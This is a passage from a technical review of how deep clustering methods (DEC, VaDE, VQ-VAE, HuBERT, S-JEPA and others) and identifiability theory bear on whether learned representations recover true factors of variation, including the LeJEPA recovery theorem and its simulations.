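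Hard assignment discards how close a point is to the boundary between clusters. With centroids at 0 and 1 and a variance of 0.1, points at 0.05 and 0.4 get the same label, although their soft assignments to the first cluster are 0.99 and 0.73. The labels differ for points at 0.49 and 0.51, whose soft assignments are 0.525 and 0.475. Soft assignment preserves the point's position *z* here, because the log ratio of the two assignments is 5(1 − 2*z*), which can be solved for *z*. In more dimensions, soft assignment to two clusters of equal variance preserves only the position along the line between their centroids.

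k-means also ignores differences in the size and spread of clusters. Wang, Huang and Liang (2024), in *SiamMM*, point out that this may not suit real data. More than 10% of the categories in ImageNet-1k are dog breeds, for example, so the dataset is unevenly spread over kinds of things even though each category has a similar number of photographs.

### Centroids in the loss or the prior

*Unsupervised Deep Embedding for Clustering Analysis* (Xie, Girshick and Farhadi, 2015) introduced deep embedded clustering (DEC), which trains an encoder and its centroids together. DEC first trains an autoencoder, discards the decoder, and runs k-means on the embeddings to get starting centroids. It then computes each point's soft assignment to cluster *k*, *r*ₖ, which is proportional to 1/(1 + *d*ₖ²), where *d*ₖ is the distance to centroid *k*. This function falls off more slowly than a Gaussian. With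 centroids at 0 and 1, a point at 0.4 belongs to the first cluster with probability 0.54.

DEC computes the training target from the assignments themselves. It squares each *r*ₖ, divides it by the cluster's total soft membership over the dataset, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the two clusters are equally large, the target for the point at 0.4 is 0.58, slightly more confident than the current 0.54. Training lowers the divergence between target and assignment, which moves the point and the centroid at 0 towards each other. Dividing by cluster size keeps large clusters from dominating. If the first cluster were twice as large as the second, the target would be 0.41 and the point would move towards the other centroid.

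Repeating this produces tight, well-separated groups. But the target sharpens whatever assignments it starts from, so it can create gaps between groups in data that had none.

DEC's clustering loss allows a trivial solution in which the encoder maps every input to the same point. All inputs then have the same soft assignment, and each cluster's total is proportional to its value in that assignment, so the target equals the assignment and the loss is zero. DEC relies on the autoencoder for a useful starting point, and training stops once fewer than 0.1% of the points change cluster between updates.

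The starting point also accounts for most of DEC's performance. Xie and colleagues measured clustering accuracy, the share of examples whose cluster matches their known label under the best one-to-one pairing of clusters and labels. On MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, k-means scored 53.5% on raw pixels and 81.8% on the autoencoder's embeddings, while DEC scored 84.3%. The clustering loss added more on a sample of 10,000 Reuters news stories, where accuracy rose from 66.6% to 72.2%. Researchers still use DEC, and *Unsupervised Deep Learning Method for Clustering KAGRA O3GK Transient Noise Data* (2026) applies it to bursts of noise in a gravitational-wave detector.

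A mixture can also replace the single Gaussian prior of a variational autoencoder. In *Variational Deep Embedding* (VaDE), Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2016) assume that a random process picks a cluster, draws a latent vector from that cluster's Gaussian, and decodes it. Training adjusts the centroids, variances and weights along with both networks. For an encoder output with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and a cluster with centroid *c* and variance *v*, the penalty on one dimension is

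½((*μ* − *c*)²/*v* + *σ*²/*v* − 1 − ln(*σ*²/*v*)).

With *c* = 0 and *v* = 1, this penalty is the ordinary VAE's. VaDE averages it over clusters, weighted by the soft assignment, and adds a second penalty for assignments that differ from the clusters' prior weights. Under the standard Gaussian prior, an encoder mean at 3 with unit variance has a penalty of 4.5 nats. If the point is instead assigned entirely to a unit-variance cluster centred at 3, the first penalty is zero. With ten equally weighted clusters, the second is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, however far apart the clusters are. The groups can therefore spread out with little penalty, while each remains a small Gaussian cloud in which points can vary continuously.

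VaDE reached 94.5% clustering accuracy on MNIST. Jiang and colleagues also trained a plain autoencoder and an ordinary VAE, then fitted a mixture to the embeddings of each, and got 82.2% and 72.9% respectively. The VAE did worse than the plain autoencoder on all five of their datasets, which suggests that a single Gaussian prior can blur groups in the data. The VAE also adds noise to its embeddings, so the prior may not be the only cause.

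Mixture priors have their own form of collapse, in which the clusters merge. The GMVAE, a related model introduced by Dilokthanakul, Mediano and colleagues (2016) in *Deep Unsupervised Clustering with Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, uses a second latent vector to set the positions of the centroids. Its loss penalises cluster assignments that differ from equal probabilities. With two clusters, the penalty is 0.11 nats when a point has a probability of 0.73 of belonging to one of them, and 0.69 nats when that probability is 1. Training can reduce the penalty to zero by moving the clusters on top of each other, which makes them equally likely.

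In a test on 10,000 points arranged along five arcs, the GMVAE merged all the groups into one large cluster, so the assignments carried no information about the arcs. Dilokthanakul and colleagues fixed this by holding the penalty constant until it exceeded a threshold. The clusters first spread out, and the penalty later merged only those that overlapped. VaDE instead starts from a pretrained autoencoder and a mixture fitted to its embeddings, because the reconstruction term is otherwise too weak early in training.

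A decoder lets a reader look at the centroids directly. DEC has no decoder after its first phase, so the closest substitute is to look at the inputs nearest to each centroid. *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) describes a GMVAE variant that decodes its centroids into typical examples, such as a loan applicant whom a classifier would accept. Each class has its own set of centroids, so the link between a centroid and a class comes from the classifier's labels rather than from clustering alone.

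### Centroids as a bottleneck

*Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the vector-quantised VAE (VQ-VAE). The model replaces each encoder output with the nearest centroid in a codebook, a finite list of learned vectors, and passes only these centroids to the decoder. An image usually yields a grid of encoder outputs and a recording yields a sequence, so a single input becomes many integer codebook indices.

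This replacement makes training difficult because a small change in the encoder's output usually leaves the nearest code unchanged, so the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. VQ-VAE instead uses a straight-through gradient, which copies the gradient at the decoder's input to the encoder's output as if no replacement had happened. Suppose the encoder outputs 0.4, the codes are 0 and 1, and the decoder would do better with a slightly higher input. The straight-through gradient might move the output to 0.45, but the decoder still receives 0. Its input jumps to 1 only when the encoder's output passes 0.5. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes these gradients as biased but effective.

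Two further terms keep encoder outputs and codes close together. Each is the squared distance between an output and its code, which is 0.16 in this example. The codebook term moves only the code, pulling it towards the outputs assigned to it, much as k-means moves a centroid towards its points. The commitment term changes only the encoder, moving its output towards the code. Without this term, the outputs could keep drifting or growing while the codes lagged behind. The outputs end up gathered around the codes, which divide the latent space into cells.

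The reconstruction error discourages the trivial solution, since a decoder that always receives the same codes cannot reconstruct different inputs. VQ-VAE also avoids the pressure that merged the GMVAE's clusters. Every assignment is hard, so its divergence from a uniform prior over *K* codes is ln *K* for every input, and the encoder cannot lower it by ignoring the input. van den Oord and colleagues present this resistance to posterior collapse as a main advantage of their model. They learn the prior over codes instead of fixing it in advance.

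Codes can still go unused, a failure called codebook collapse. If the encoder outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the codes are at 0, 1 and 5, the code at 5 is never the nearest, so the codebook term never moves it. In a severe case, a few codes near the initial outputs receive all the data. A common remedy is to move unused codes onto recent encoder outputs. Unused codes are easy to spot because they have no members.

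A code that is in use can be hard to interpret. Codes are numbered arbitrarily, so code 17 need not resemble code 18. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* notes that each code can correspond to a particular feature of the input, independently of the others, but the loss does not require this. If the decoder combines codes from neighbouring positions, its output for the same code can also vary with the codes around it, so decoding a code once shows only what it contributes in that context.

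### Centroids as a prediction target

Clusters can also serve as labels that a network learns to predict. DeepCluster runs k-means on a network's embeddings of images, trains the network to classify each image by its cluster number, then repeats the clustering with the improved embeddings. A network that put every image in the same cluster would make the labels trivial to predict. To prevent this, DeepCluster refills empty clusters and draws training images evenly from all clusters.

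SwAV avoids the separate clustering step. It assigns two altered views of each image to learned prototypes and trains the network to predict one view's assignment from the other view. As Wang and colleagues note, SwAV computes the assignments with the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which spreads each batch evenly over the prototypes. With 300 images and three prototypes, each prototype would receive a total membership of 100. This prevents a single cluster from dominating but imposes equal sizes on groups that may be unequal in the data.

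In DINO, a student network learns to match the output of a teacher, which is a slowly updated average of earlier versions of the student. Each output is a probability distribution over prototypes. Two operations on the teacher's outputs prevent opposite kinds of collapse. Centring subtracts a running average of those outputs, so that the same prototype does not score highest for every image. Sharpening makes each distribution more confident, so that the outputs cannot all be uniform.

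HuBERT applies cluster prediction to speech by hiding stretches of a recording and training the network to predict the cluster of each hidden 20-millisecond frame. In the first round, k-means clusters the frames by their mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which are standard measurements of the sound spectrum. The encoder cannot change these measurements, so it cannot make the task trivial by collapsing. Before the second round, training stops while k-means clusters the whole collection again, using features from an inner layer of the network instead.

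*S-JEPA* (Ioannides, Kieback and colleagues, 2026) replaces HuBERT's hard labels with the soft assignments of a Gaussian mixture. If *r* is the mixture's assignment for a frame and *p* is the network's prediction, the loss is the average of KL(*r* ‖ *p*) over the chosen frames. Predicting a distribution helps when a hidden stretch could contain either of two sounds. If the sounds are equally likely and their embeddings are 0 and 1, a network trained with squared error would predict the average, 0.5, which may match neither sound, a problem described in *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Huang, 2026). A soft cluster target can instead give each sound a probability of one half.

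S-JEPA trains in two phases. The first fits a mixture of 100 Gaussians to MFCCs, freezes it, and trains the network to predict the resulting assignments. The second fits a new mixture of 500 Gaussians to the features of a slowly updated copy of the encoder. This mixture changes a little after every batch, so training never has to stop for a full re-clustering. No gradient flows through the mixture. S-JEPA chooses which layer to cluster by measuring how evenly each layer's variation spreads over different directions, and it switched from layer 2 to layer 4 (counting from 0) midway through the second phase. Early in this phase the loss covers both hidden and visible frames, and later it covers only hidden ones.

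If the copy of the encoder is updated quickly, the targets keep shifting, and if it is updated slowly, the mixture describes outdated features. S-JEPA alternates between a fast and a slow rate, which average over roughly the last 1,000 and 10,000 training steps. The frozen mixture prevents collapse in the first phase, but the mixture is no longer frozen in the second. If the encoder's outputs became constant and the mixture adapted to them, the assignments would be constant and easy to predict. The pretrained start and the slow updates make this less likely, but the loss doesn't rule it out.

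*Soft Clustering Anchors for Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (Ioannides, Kieback and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, trains a network to predict latent vectors and match a frozen mixture fitted to sound spectra. Without this anchor, a speech recogniser trained on the frozen embeddings had a word error rate of 100%. The embeddings also collapsed if the mixture's weight fell to zero after the early stages of training, so the final method keeps it at 1% of its initial value.

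The same experiments show that a count of active clusters can mislead. A comparison network trained on hard k-means labels used 978 of its 1,024 clusters, but very unevenly. The entropy of its cluster use was 31% of the maximum, which is equivalent to using about nine clusters equally. Two networks anchored to the mixture reached 85% and 98%, equivalent to using about 360 and 890 clusters equally.

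However, clusters can be used evenly without being meaningful. Phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, typically last 50 to 200 milliseconds, so clusters that matched them would stay the same from one frame to the next 60% to 90% of the time. The comparison network's clusters stayed the same 75% of the time, compared with 40% and 30% for the anchored networks. The comparison network's figure may be higher partly because a few clusters dominate, but the anchored networks' clusters change too often to be phonemes.

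S-JEPA's clusters also change faster than phonemes. Ioannides and colleagues examined the network's predictions for 153,000 frames. Many were confident, with an entropy below 0.3 bits, while a second group lay near 1 bit, the entropy of an even choice between two clusters. The entropy exceeded 1 bit for 36.6% of frames. They take this as direct evidence that soft targets preserve ambiguity that hard targets would discard, but they did not train an equivalent network on hard targets for comparison. Such a network would also output probabilities, and if two labels were equally common in some context, its best prediction would be an even split. The entropies therefore cannot show how much of the ambiguity comes from soft targets.

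Cluster targets constrain the encoder's geometry only indirectly. In S-JEPA, a small three-layer network predicts clusters from the encoder's features, so the clusters need not be compact or easy to separate in the encoder's latent space. A linear probe on the trained encoder identified phonemes with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for HuBERT, but a non-linear probe reached 88.0%, compared with HuBERT's 86.5%. S-JEPA seems to hold more of its phonetic information than HuBERT does in a form that a linear probe cannot recover.

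### Who chooses the clusters, and what is left to inspect

Methods that use centroids as targets often need only the encoder after training. S-JEPA discards its mixture, its predictor and the network that computes cluster probabilities. A reader can run k-means on the encoder's embeddings, but the resulting clusters may differ from those used in training.

| Method | Number of clusters | What a reader can inspect afterwards |
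|---|---|---|
| DEC | Set to the number of known categories in the main tests | Centroids and their nearest inputs |
| VaDE | Set to the number of known categories in the main tests | Members, decoded centroids and new samples from each cluster |
| GMVAE | Fixed in advance, though clusters can merge | Members and decoded samples |
| VQ-VAE | Size of the codebook, fixed in advance | The codes for each part of an input, and the effect of swapping them |
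| DeepCluster, SwAV, DINO | Fixed in advance | The encoder, and centroids or prototypes if someone saves them |
| HuBERT | 100, then 500 | The encoder, and the k-means centroids if someone saves them |
| S-JEPA | 100, then 500, to match HuBERT | The encoder |

The number of clusters affects what each cluster appears to represent. With seven clusters, VaDE grouped the digit 4 with 9 and 3 with 8. When given 14, it split the digit 0 into fat and thin versions and the digit 1 into upright and slanted versions. These groups are easy to describe, but neither set matches the ten digits. DEC and VaDE achieved their high accuracies in runs where the researchers supplied the correct number of clusters, which is a modest form of supervision.

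Choosing the number of clusters from the data does not necessarily recover the expected categories. Xie and colleagues computed the ratio of DEC's training loss to its held-out loss for different numbers of clusters. The ratio dropped sharply between nine and ten clusters, a sign of overfitting, so they concluded that nine was best. Nine clusters also agreed best with the digit labels, because DEC grouped 4s and 9s together. The two digits have similar shapes, and nothing in the images indicates that the difference matters to people.

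SiamMM starts with many clusters and merges pairs whose centroids are unusually close compared with the average distance. Wang and colleagues report that it ends with about as many clusters as ImageNet has classes, and that the clusters strongly resemble the hidden labels. That many clusters are far easier to inspect than the 100,000 that some earlier work recommended, which is a hundred times the number of classes. The designer still partly determines the final number by choosing how close two centroids must be before they merge.

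### Why a cluster need not be a category

k-means rewards compactness, which can hide even an obvious boundary. Suppose disc sizes vary smoothly and evenly over a range, and contribute a variance of 16 to the pixels. The discs come in exactly two brightnesses, which contribute a variance of 4. If k-means divides the drawings by brightness, the variance within each cluster is 16. If it cuts the range of sizes in half, the variance due to size falls from 16 to 4, and the total is 8. With two clusters, k-means therefore divides the drawings by size and ignores the real division into bright and dim.

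A mixture that fits a separate variance to each dimension could find the two brightnesses, because it can describe them as two long, thin clusters. The same data can therefore yield different groups under different objectives. Theoretical results on mixture priors can narrow down which representations fit the data under stated assumptions, but they don't label the clusters.

Reconstruction has a similar bias, as in an ordinary VAE. A two-entry codebook trained to minimise pixel error in these drawings would also divide them by size. Larger codebooks can represent both factors, but they still use codes mainly where the pixels vary most.

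Training a network to predict hidden frames encourages it to encode anything that makes the targets easier to guess, including properties unrelated to the intended categories. A speaker's voice and the sound of the room can help because they persist throughout a recording. A linear probe on S-JEPA's embeddings identified which chapter of an audiobook a recording came from with 93.2% accuracy. Speakers often read several chapters, so the probe needed cues from delivery or the recording session as well as from the voice. The probe tested the embeddings rather than individual clusters, but it shows that predicting clusters of sound left much more than speech sounds in the representation.

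The images nearest a centroid can suggest the wrong name for its cluster. On a dataset of photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals, DEC separated aeroplanes, cars and trucks fairly well, but it grouped some animals by pose instead of species. Someone who looked at the ten images nearest the centroid of such a group might name the cluster after the most common animal among them. That name would be wrong for a different animal in the same pose.

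## What theory says can be recovered from data

If two representations fit the data and satisfy a regulariser equally well, the training objective does not determine which one a network learns. A factor such as size may then have its own axis in one trained network and be spread over several axes in another. A representation is identifiable if the data and the objective together determine it up to a stated set of changes. Identifiability theorems usually assume unlimited data and perfect training, so a larger dataset cannot remove any ambiguity they leave.

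### Four kinds of ambiguity

Suppose size *s* and brightness *b* generate the grey discs. Relabelling changes only the order of the dimensions, so that *z*₁ holds brightness and *z*₂ holds size. Rescaling changes the units or sign of a dimension, so that it holds, for example, −2*s* instead of *s*. Some theorems also allow uneven stretching, such as *s*³. Relabelling and rescaling don't make the dimensions much harder to interpret, because a few examples show which dimension follows size and in which direction.

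A rotation reduces interpretability more, because it can turn every dimension into a weighted sum of factors, as in the mixed encoder. After arbitrary non-linear mixing, even a linear probe may fail to recover the factors, although a more flexible model could still compute them.

A Gaussian prior cannot rule out a rotation. Let *s* and *b* be independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one, and define

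*u* = (*s* + *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*s* − *b*)/√2.

*u* and *v* each have variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0. Because they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent, so they have the same joint distribution as *s* and *b*. A disc with *s* = 1 and *b* = −1 has *u* = 0 and *v* = 1.41. A decoder can draw it by computing *s* = (*u* + *v*)/√2 and *b* = (*u* − *v*)/√2, which only requires different weights in its first layer. The two models generate the same drawings equally often, so they fit any collection of drawings equally well. The drawings alone therefore can't distinguish the models, although a VAE's diagonal noise can still favour one model over the other.

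### The impossibility theorem

The same problem arose earlier in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources, such as voices in a room, from mixtures of them, such as microphone recordings. If the mixing is linear and the sources are not Gaussian, ICA can recover them up to order and scale. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* that the sources are not identifiable if the mixing may be non-linear.

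Independence is too weak a requirement, as a short construction shows. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be any two continuous measurements. Let *y*₁ be the percentile of *x*₁ in the dataset, and let *y*₂ be the percentile of *x*₂ among inputs that share the same *x*₁. Knowing *y*₁ then gives no information about *y*₂, so the two are independent however the data arose. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the values of two pixels, *y*₁ is the percentile rank of the first pixel's value. This is a valid "independent component", but it need not correspond to any factor.

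In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a version of this result for disentanglement. If two or more independent factors have a probability density, then infinitely many one-to-one functions *f* leave the joint distribution of the factors unchanged, even though every output of *f* depends on every factor.

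To build *f*, the proof replaces each factor by its percentile, converts the percentiles to standard Gaussian values, rotates these values, and then undoes the first two steps. The rotation leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, so the final values have the same distribution as the original factors. With two factors, any angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees gives a suitable *f*.

Suppose size and brightness vary uniformly, and take a disc at the 84th percentile for size and the 50th for brightness. The corresponding Gaussian values are 1 and 0. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives 0.71 and 0.71, which are both at the 76th percentile. If only the brightness rises, to the 84th percentile, the outputs move to the 92nd and 50th percentiles, so changing one factor changes both outputs. When factors are uniform, a penalty on total correlation could favour the aligned axes over a plain rotation,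 but it does not exclude this curved version, which also has zero total correlation.

Two worlds could produce the same drawings equally often, even if the true factors are *s* and *b* in one and the two outputs of *f* in the other. An unsupervised method receives only the drawings, so it cannot tell which world produced them, even though a representation that is disentangled in one world is entangled in the other.

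The impossibility theorem covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also assumes that the method is given separate observations, without labels, time order or known pairs. A method can still give the right answer in one of the two worlds. Because *f* is one-to-one, the factors remain computable from the representation, so the theorem does not limit what a flexible probe could decode. Locatello and colleagues conclude that recovering the factors requires assumptions about the model that single out a set of solutions, and assumptions about the data under which those solutions are the true ones.

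### Extra information that restores recovery

Observations in a dataset are often related to each other. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* notes that work on non-linear ICA has moved towards time-dependent and grouped data, where these relationships can help identify the sources.

Suppose the drawings come in two labelled batches. Size has a variance of 1 in batch A and 4 in batch B, while brightness has a variance of 1 in both. In batch A, the mixed dimensions *u* and *v* are uncorrelated, as before. In batch B, each has a variance of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, which gives a correlation of 0.6. The aligned dimensions are uncorrelated in both batches. A model whose dimensions must be independent within each batch can therefore fit the data with the aligned dimensions but not with the mixed ones.

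*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into the iVAE, a variational autoencoder with recovery guarantees. The batch label is an auxiliary variable, meaning that the experimenter observes it with each input and it changes the distribution of the factors. A time stamp or a class label could play the same role. Two batches are enough to rule out the 45-degree rotation above, but ruling out non-linear mixing takes more. With *n* factors and *k* adjustable parameters for each factor's distribution, the theorem requires at least *nk* + 1 values of the auxiliary variable with sufficiently different effects. Two factors whose means and variances both change therefore require at least five values.

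If these and some smoothness conditions hold, the iVAE recovers the factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each. If the auxiliary variable changes only the means of Gaussian factors, the recovered factors may still be linear mixtures of the true ones. The experimenter also has to find a suitable auxiliary variable, which is a form of supervision even when it doesn't label any factor.

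Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of Deep Generative Models without Auxiliary Information*, do without the observed label. They assume that the latent vectors follow a Gaussian mixture, as in VaDE, and that the decoder is piecewise affine. Such a decoder divides the latent space into regions and applies a linear formula plus a constant in each, as many common neural networks do. Together, these assumptions limit the ways non-linear mixing can go undetected, because the density of a Gaussian mixture in any small region determines the whole mixture.

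A mixture prior alone still leaves an affine ambiguity, which includes rotation, stretching and shifts. If the latent space rotates, the learned centroids can rotate with it, and the result is another Gaussian mixture that fits equally well. To recover individual axes, the dimensions must also be independent within each cluster, and the ratio of variances between some pair of clusters must differ from one dimension to the next. Clusters shaped like batches A and B meet the variance condition, since the ratio is 4 for size and 1 for brightness. Round clusters, which k-means works best on, have the same ratio in every dimension, so the axes can still rotate. The guarantee also requires the data to come from such a mixture, so it doesn't cover disc sizes that vary evenly over a range.

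### When LeJEPA recovers the factors

These results about generative models do not cover LeJEPA, because it has no decoder. But LeJEPA trains on pairs of views, and *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves what such pairs can contribute.

They assume a world with *N* independent factors *z*, each a standard Gaussian, and an unknown function *g* that turns them into an observation *x* = *g*(*z*). Each observation has a partner with factors

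*z*′ = *ρz* + √(1 − *ρ*²) *η*,

where *η* is independent Gaussian noise and *ρ* is a correlation between 0 and 1, the same for every factor. The two observations could be nearby frames of a video. At *ρ* = 0.9, a disc of size 2 has a partner whose size averages 1.8 and varies around this value with a variance of 0.19.

The encoder *f* produces *N* numbers from each observation. Let *h* = *f* ∘ *g* stand for the whole route from true factors to embedding. The theorem assumes that SIGReg has fully succeeded, so that *h*(*z*) is an isotropic standard Gaussian, and asks which *h* then has the lowest alignment loss. Each dimension has variance one, so the loss is

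E‖*h*(*z*′) − *h*(*z*)‖² = 2*N* − 2 Σ E[*h*ᵢ(*z*′)*h*ᵢ(*z*)].

Minimising it means making each dimension as correlated as possible between the two views.

Klindt and colleagues calculate this correlation with Hermite polynomials, which begin *s*, *s*² − 1 and *s*³ − 3*s*. Together with a constant, they can represent any function of a Gaussian variable that has finite variance. For the quadratic one, averaging over the noise gives

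E[*s*′² − 1 | *s*] = *ρ*²*s*² + (1 − *ρ*²) − 1 = *ρ*²(*s*² − 1),

so its correlation between views is *ρ*². A polynomial of degree *d* has correlation *ρ*ᵈ. With several factors, products such as *sb* count as quadratic too. Different polynomials are uncorrelated across views, so the correlation of any feature is a weighted average

*w*₁*ρ* + *w*₂*ρ*² + *w*₃*ρ*³ + …,

where *w*ᵈ is the share of its variance at degree *d*. At *ρ* = 0.9, a linear feature reaches 0.9. If 20% of its variance is quadratic, the correlation drops to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882.

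Any non-linearity therefore raises the loss, and at the optimum every dimension is a weighted sum of the factors. The dimensions must also be uncorrelated with variance one, which makes the matrix of weights *Q* orthogonal. The result is *h*(*z*) = *Qz*, a rotation of the true factors, possibly with a reflection. The embedding also changes between views as the factors do, with the same *ρ*.

The pairs rule out non-linear mixing. Klindt and colleagues consider a map that rotates each point of a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud about its centre by an angle proportional to its distance from the centre. This twists the cloud into a spiral but leaves its distribution exactly Gaussian. An encoder that left the twist in place would satisfy SIGReg perfectly but would not minimise the alignment loss, because the twist is non-linear and lowers the correlation between the members of each pair.

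The Gaussian regulariser imposes more than this proof needs. The proof depends on the underlying factors in the world being Gaussian, but the embeddings only need to be whitened, meaning that each dimension has mean zero and variance one and is uncorrelated with the others.

### Why the factors have to be Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that whitening and alignment guarantee linear recovery only if the factors are Gaussian. The result applies when the factors are independent, their distribution is the same in both views, and changes consist of a deterministic part plus independent noise. The argument is even shorter for an exactly Gaussian embedding, because if *h* = *Qz* is a standard Gaussian, then so is *z* = *Q*ᵀ*h*.

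The proof for whitened embeddings treats the change between views as a small random drift. A factor with density *p* keeps its distribution under this drift only if its average change at *z* is proportional to the slope of ln *p*(*z*). Alignment favours the feature that changes most slowly, and *z* itself can be that feature only if its average change is proportional to −*z*. The slope of ln *p* is then linear, so ln *p* is quadratic and *p* is a Gaussian.

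Other distributions yield a curved version of the factor. If size is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and drifts at random within these limits, the slowest feature is sin(*πs*/2), which preserves the order of disc sizes but compresses the differences among the largest discs and among the smallest. Klindt and colleagues suggest that, when all factors share one non-Gaussian distribution and change in the same way, the embedding is a rotation of such curved factors, but they leave a rigorous treatment to future work.

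Gaussian factors must also change at similar rates to be recoverable. Suppose the correlation between views is 0.95 for size, *s*, and 0.85 for brightness. The quadratic feature *s*² − 1 then has a correlation of 0.95² ≈ 0.90, higher than that of brightness. A two-dimensional encoder constrained only by whitening would therefore do best by storing size and its square and leaving out brightness. Klindt and colleagues observed this substitution experimentally. They describe equal rates as necessary, but their derivation requires only that the fastest factor change less than twice as fast as the slowest.

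Smaller differences in rate do not reveal the axes either. If the correlation between views is 0.95 for size and 0.92 for brightness, the aligned encoder's correlations total 1.87. The mixed encoder has a correlation of 0.935 in each dimension, which gives the same total. Sprekeler, Zito and Wiskott (2014) do use such differences in *An Extension of Slow Feature Analysis for Nonlinear Blind Source Separation*, extracting one factor at a time, starting with the slowest. Their method can recover individual factors up to order and stretching, but Klindt and colleagues call it fragile because errors build up from one factor to the next.

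### How close is close enough

Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so Klindt and colleagues bound the error. Let *δ* be the amount by which the alignment loss exceeds that of a linear encoder with the same variance, and let *ε* measure how far the embedding's covariance matrix is from the identity. With *D* = *δ*/(2*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)), some orthogonal matrix *Q* satisfies

E‖*h*(*z*) − *Qz*‖² ≤ *D* + (*ε* + *D*)².

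The denominator is the increase in loss when one unit of variance moves from linear to quadratic features. This move lowers the correlation from *ρ* to *ρ*², which raises the loss by 2(*ρ* − *ρ*²). At *ρ* = 0.9 the increase is 0.18, so an excess loss of 0.018 allows at most 0.1 units of non-linear variance. With *ε* = 0.1, the squared error is at most 0.1 + 0.2² = 0.14, compared with a total variance of 2 for the two disc factors.

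The bound is much looser when the views are nearly identical. At *ρ* = 0.99, the same *δ* and *ε* give 1.93, which is almost the whole variance. The alignment loss shrinks as *ρ* approaches 1, so close pairs are not necessarily worse in practice, but a low loss is weaker evidence when *ρ* is high. The bound is hard to use for real photographs, because computing *δ* requires the true *ρ* and the theorem behind the bound assumes Gaussian factors.

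### Simulations with known factors

Klindt and colleagues tested the theorem by scrambling between 2 and 4,096 Gaussian factors with an invertible neural network. They measured *R*², the share of variance in the true factors that a linear model can predict. It was between 0.72 and 0.78 for the scrambled observations and above 0.999 for LeJEPA's embeddings at every size up to 2,048 dimensions. At 4,096 dimensions, LeJEPA's *R*² fell to 0.66 with batches of 256 but was 0.9994 with batches of 1,024. VICReg, which controls only the variances and correlations of the embedding, did equally well up to 2,048 dimensions, as expected from the proof.

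The simulation made the task much easier by using an encoder with the same architecture as the inverse of the scrambling network, exactly Gaussian factors, and unlimited fresh training data. The result therefore shows that optimisation can find the predicted solution in many dimensions, but not whether an ordinary image network would find it.

In smaller simulations, a SIGReg weight of 0.5 gave an *R*² close to zero even though the embedding's covariance was almost ideal. The best results came with weights of 0.001 to 0.005, below the 0.05 that Balestriero and LeCun recommend as a starting value. Klindt and colleagues found that the excess alignment loss predicted recovery far better than the whitening error did.

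They also varied the shape of the factors' distribution, from heavy-tailed to nearly uniform. Every method tested recovered Gaussian factors best. With heavy tails, SIGReg stayed accurate over a wider range than VICReg, so the full Gaussian target can help when the theorem's assumptions fail, even though the theorem doesn't require it.

In practice nobody knows the number of factors, so the embedding may have too many or too few dimensions. When there were eight factors and only four dimensions, the encoder kept a four-dimensional part of the factor space and discarded the rest, for an *R*² of 0.49. In one simulation with surplus dimensions, the extra dimensions carried no additional variance. In another, with two factors and eight dimensions, a linear model predicted the factors from the embedding with an *R*² of 0.98, but predicted the embedding from the factors with an *R*² of only 0.61.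 The extra dimensions held non-linear functions of the same two factors, so the eight dimensions did not represent eight separate properties.

### A robot arm and natural photographs

Klindt and colleagues ran a harder test on a simulated robot arm with two joints, whose angles determine its pose. The encoder sees only rendered images of 64 × 64 pixels. When they drew the angles from a Gaussian and changed them as the theorem assumes, *R*² reached 0.95 for close pairs. They then used recordings of the arm under a trained controller, pairing images between 1 and 64 frames apart. On these recordings, a linear function of the joint angles explained at most half of the variance in the embedding.

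That figure overstates the failure. Predicting the angles from the embedding gave an *R*² of 0.80 for the shoulder and 0.78 for the wrist when the images were eight frames apart. Both angles were therefore still largely decodable, although the embedding was no longer close to a rotation of them. With images one frame apart, the wrist was not linearly decodable at all, probably because such pairs are nearly identical and provide little information for alignment.

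The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of non-Gaussian factors. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded angles were non-Gaussian, changed at different rates and could wrap around, all of which violate the assumptions. Both encoders were also scored on images with Gaussian joint angles, so the encoder trained on recordings was tested on poses distributed differently from its training data, which alone could have lowered its scores.

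The Gaussian encoder was useful for planning. A straight line through its latent space corresponded to a nearly straight movement of the joints. Klindt and colleagues prove that rotating the embedding leaves the best plan unchanged if the planning objective depends only on quantities that rotation preserves, such as distances. A planner can therefore use a rotated embedding without finding the original axes, but a person who wants to read size from a single coordinate has to find them first.

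For natural photographs, the true factors are unknown. Klindt and colleagues therefore used ImageNet-X, which has human annotations of 17 properties such as pose, colour and background, and fitted linear probes to several image encoders. Nine properties had enough examples for a fair comparison. LeJEPA's probes were correct 67.7% of the time on average across these nine, where chance is 50%. Two other methods trained on the same images, iBOT and DINO, reached 62.8% and 58.9%. DINO's successors DINOv2 and DINOv3, trained on far more images, reached 65.6% and 64.5%. Probes on an untrained network scored 54.5%, and probes on raw pixels scored 53.3%.

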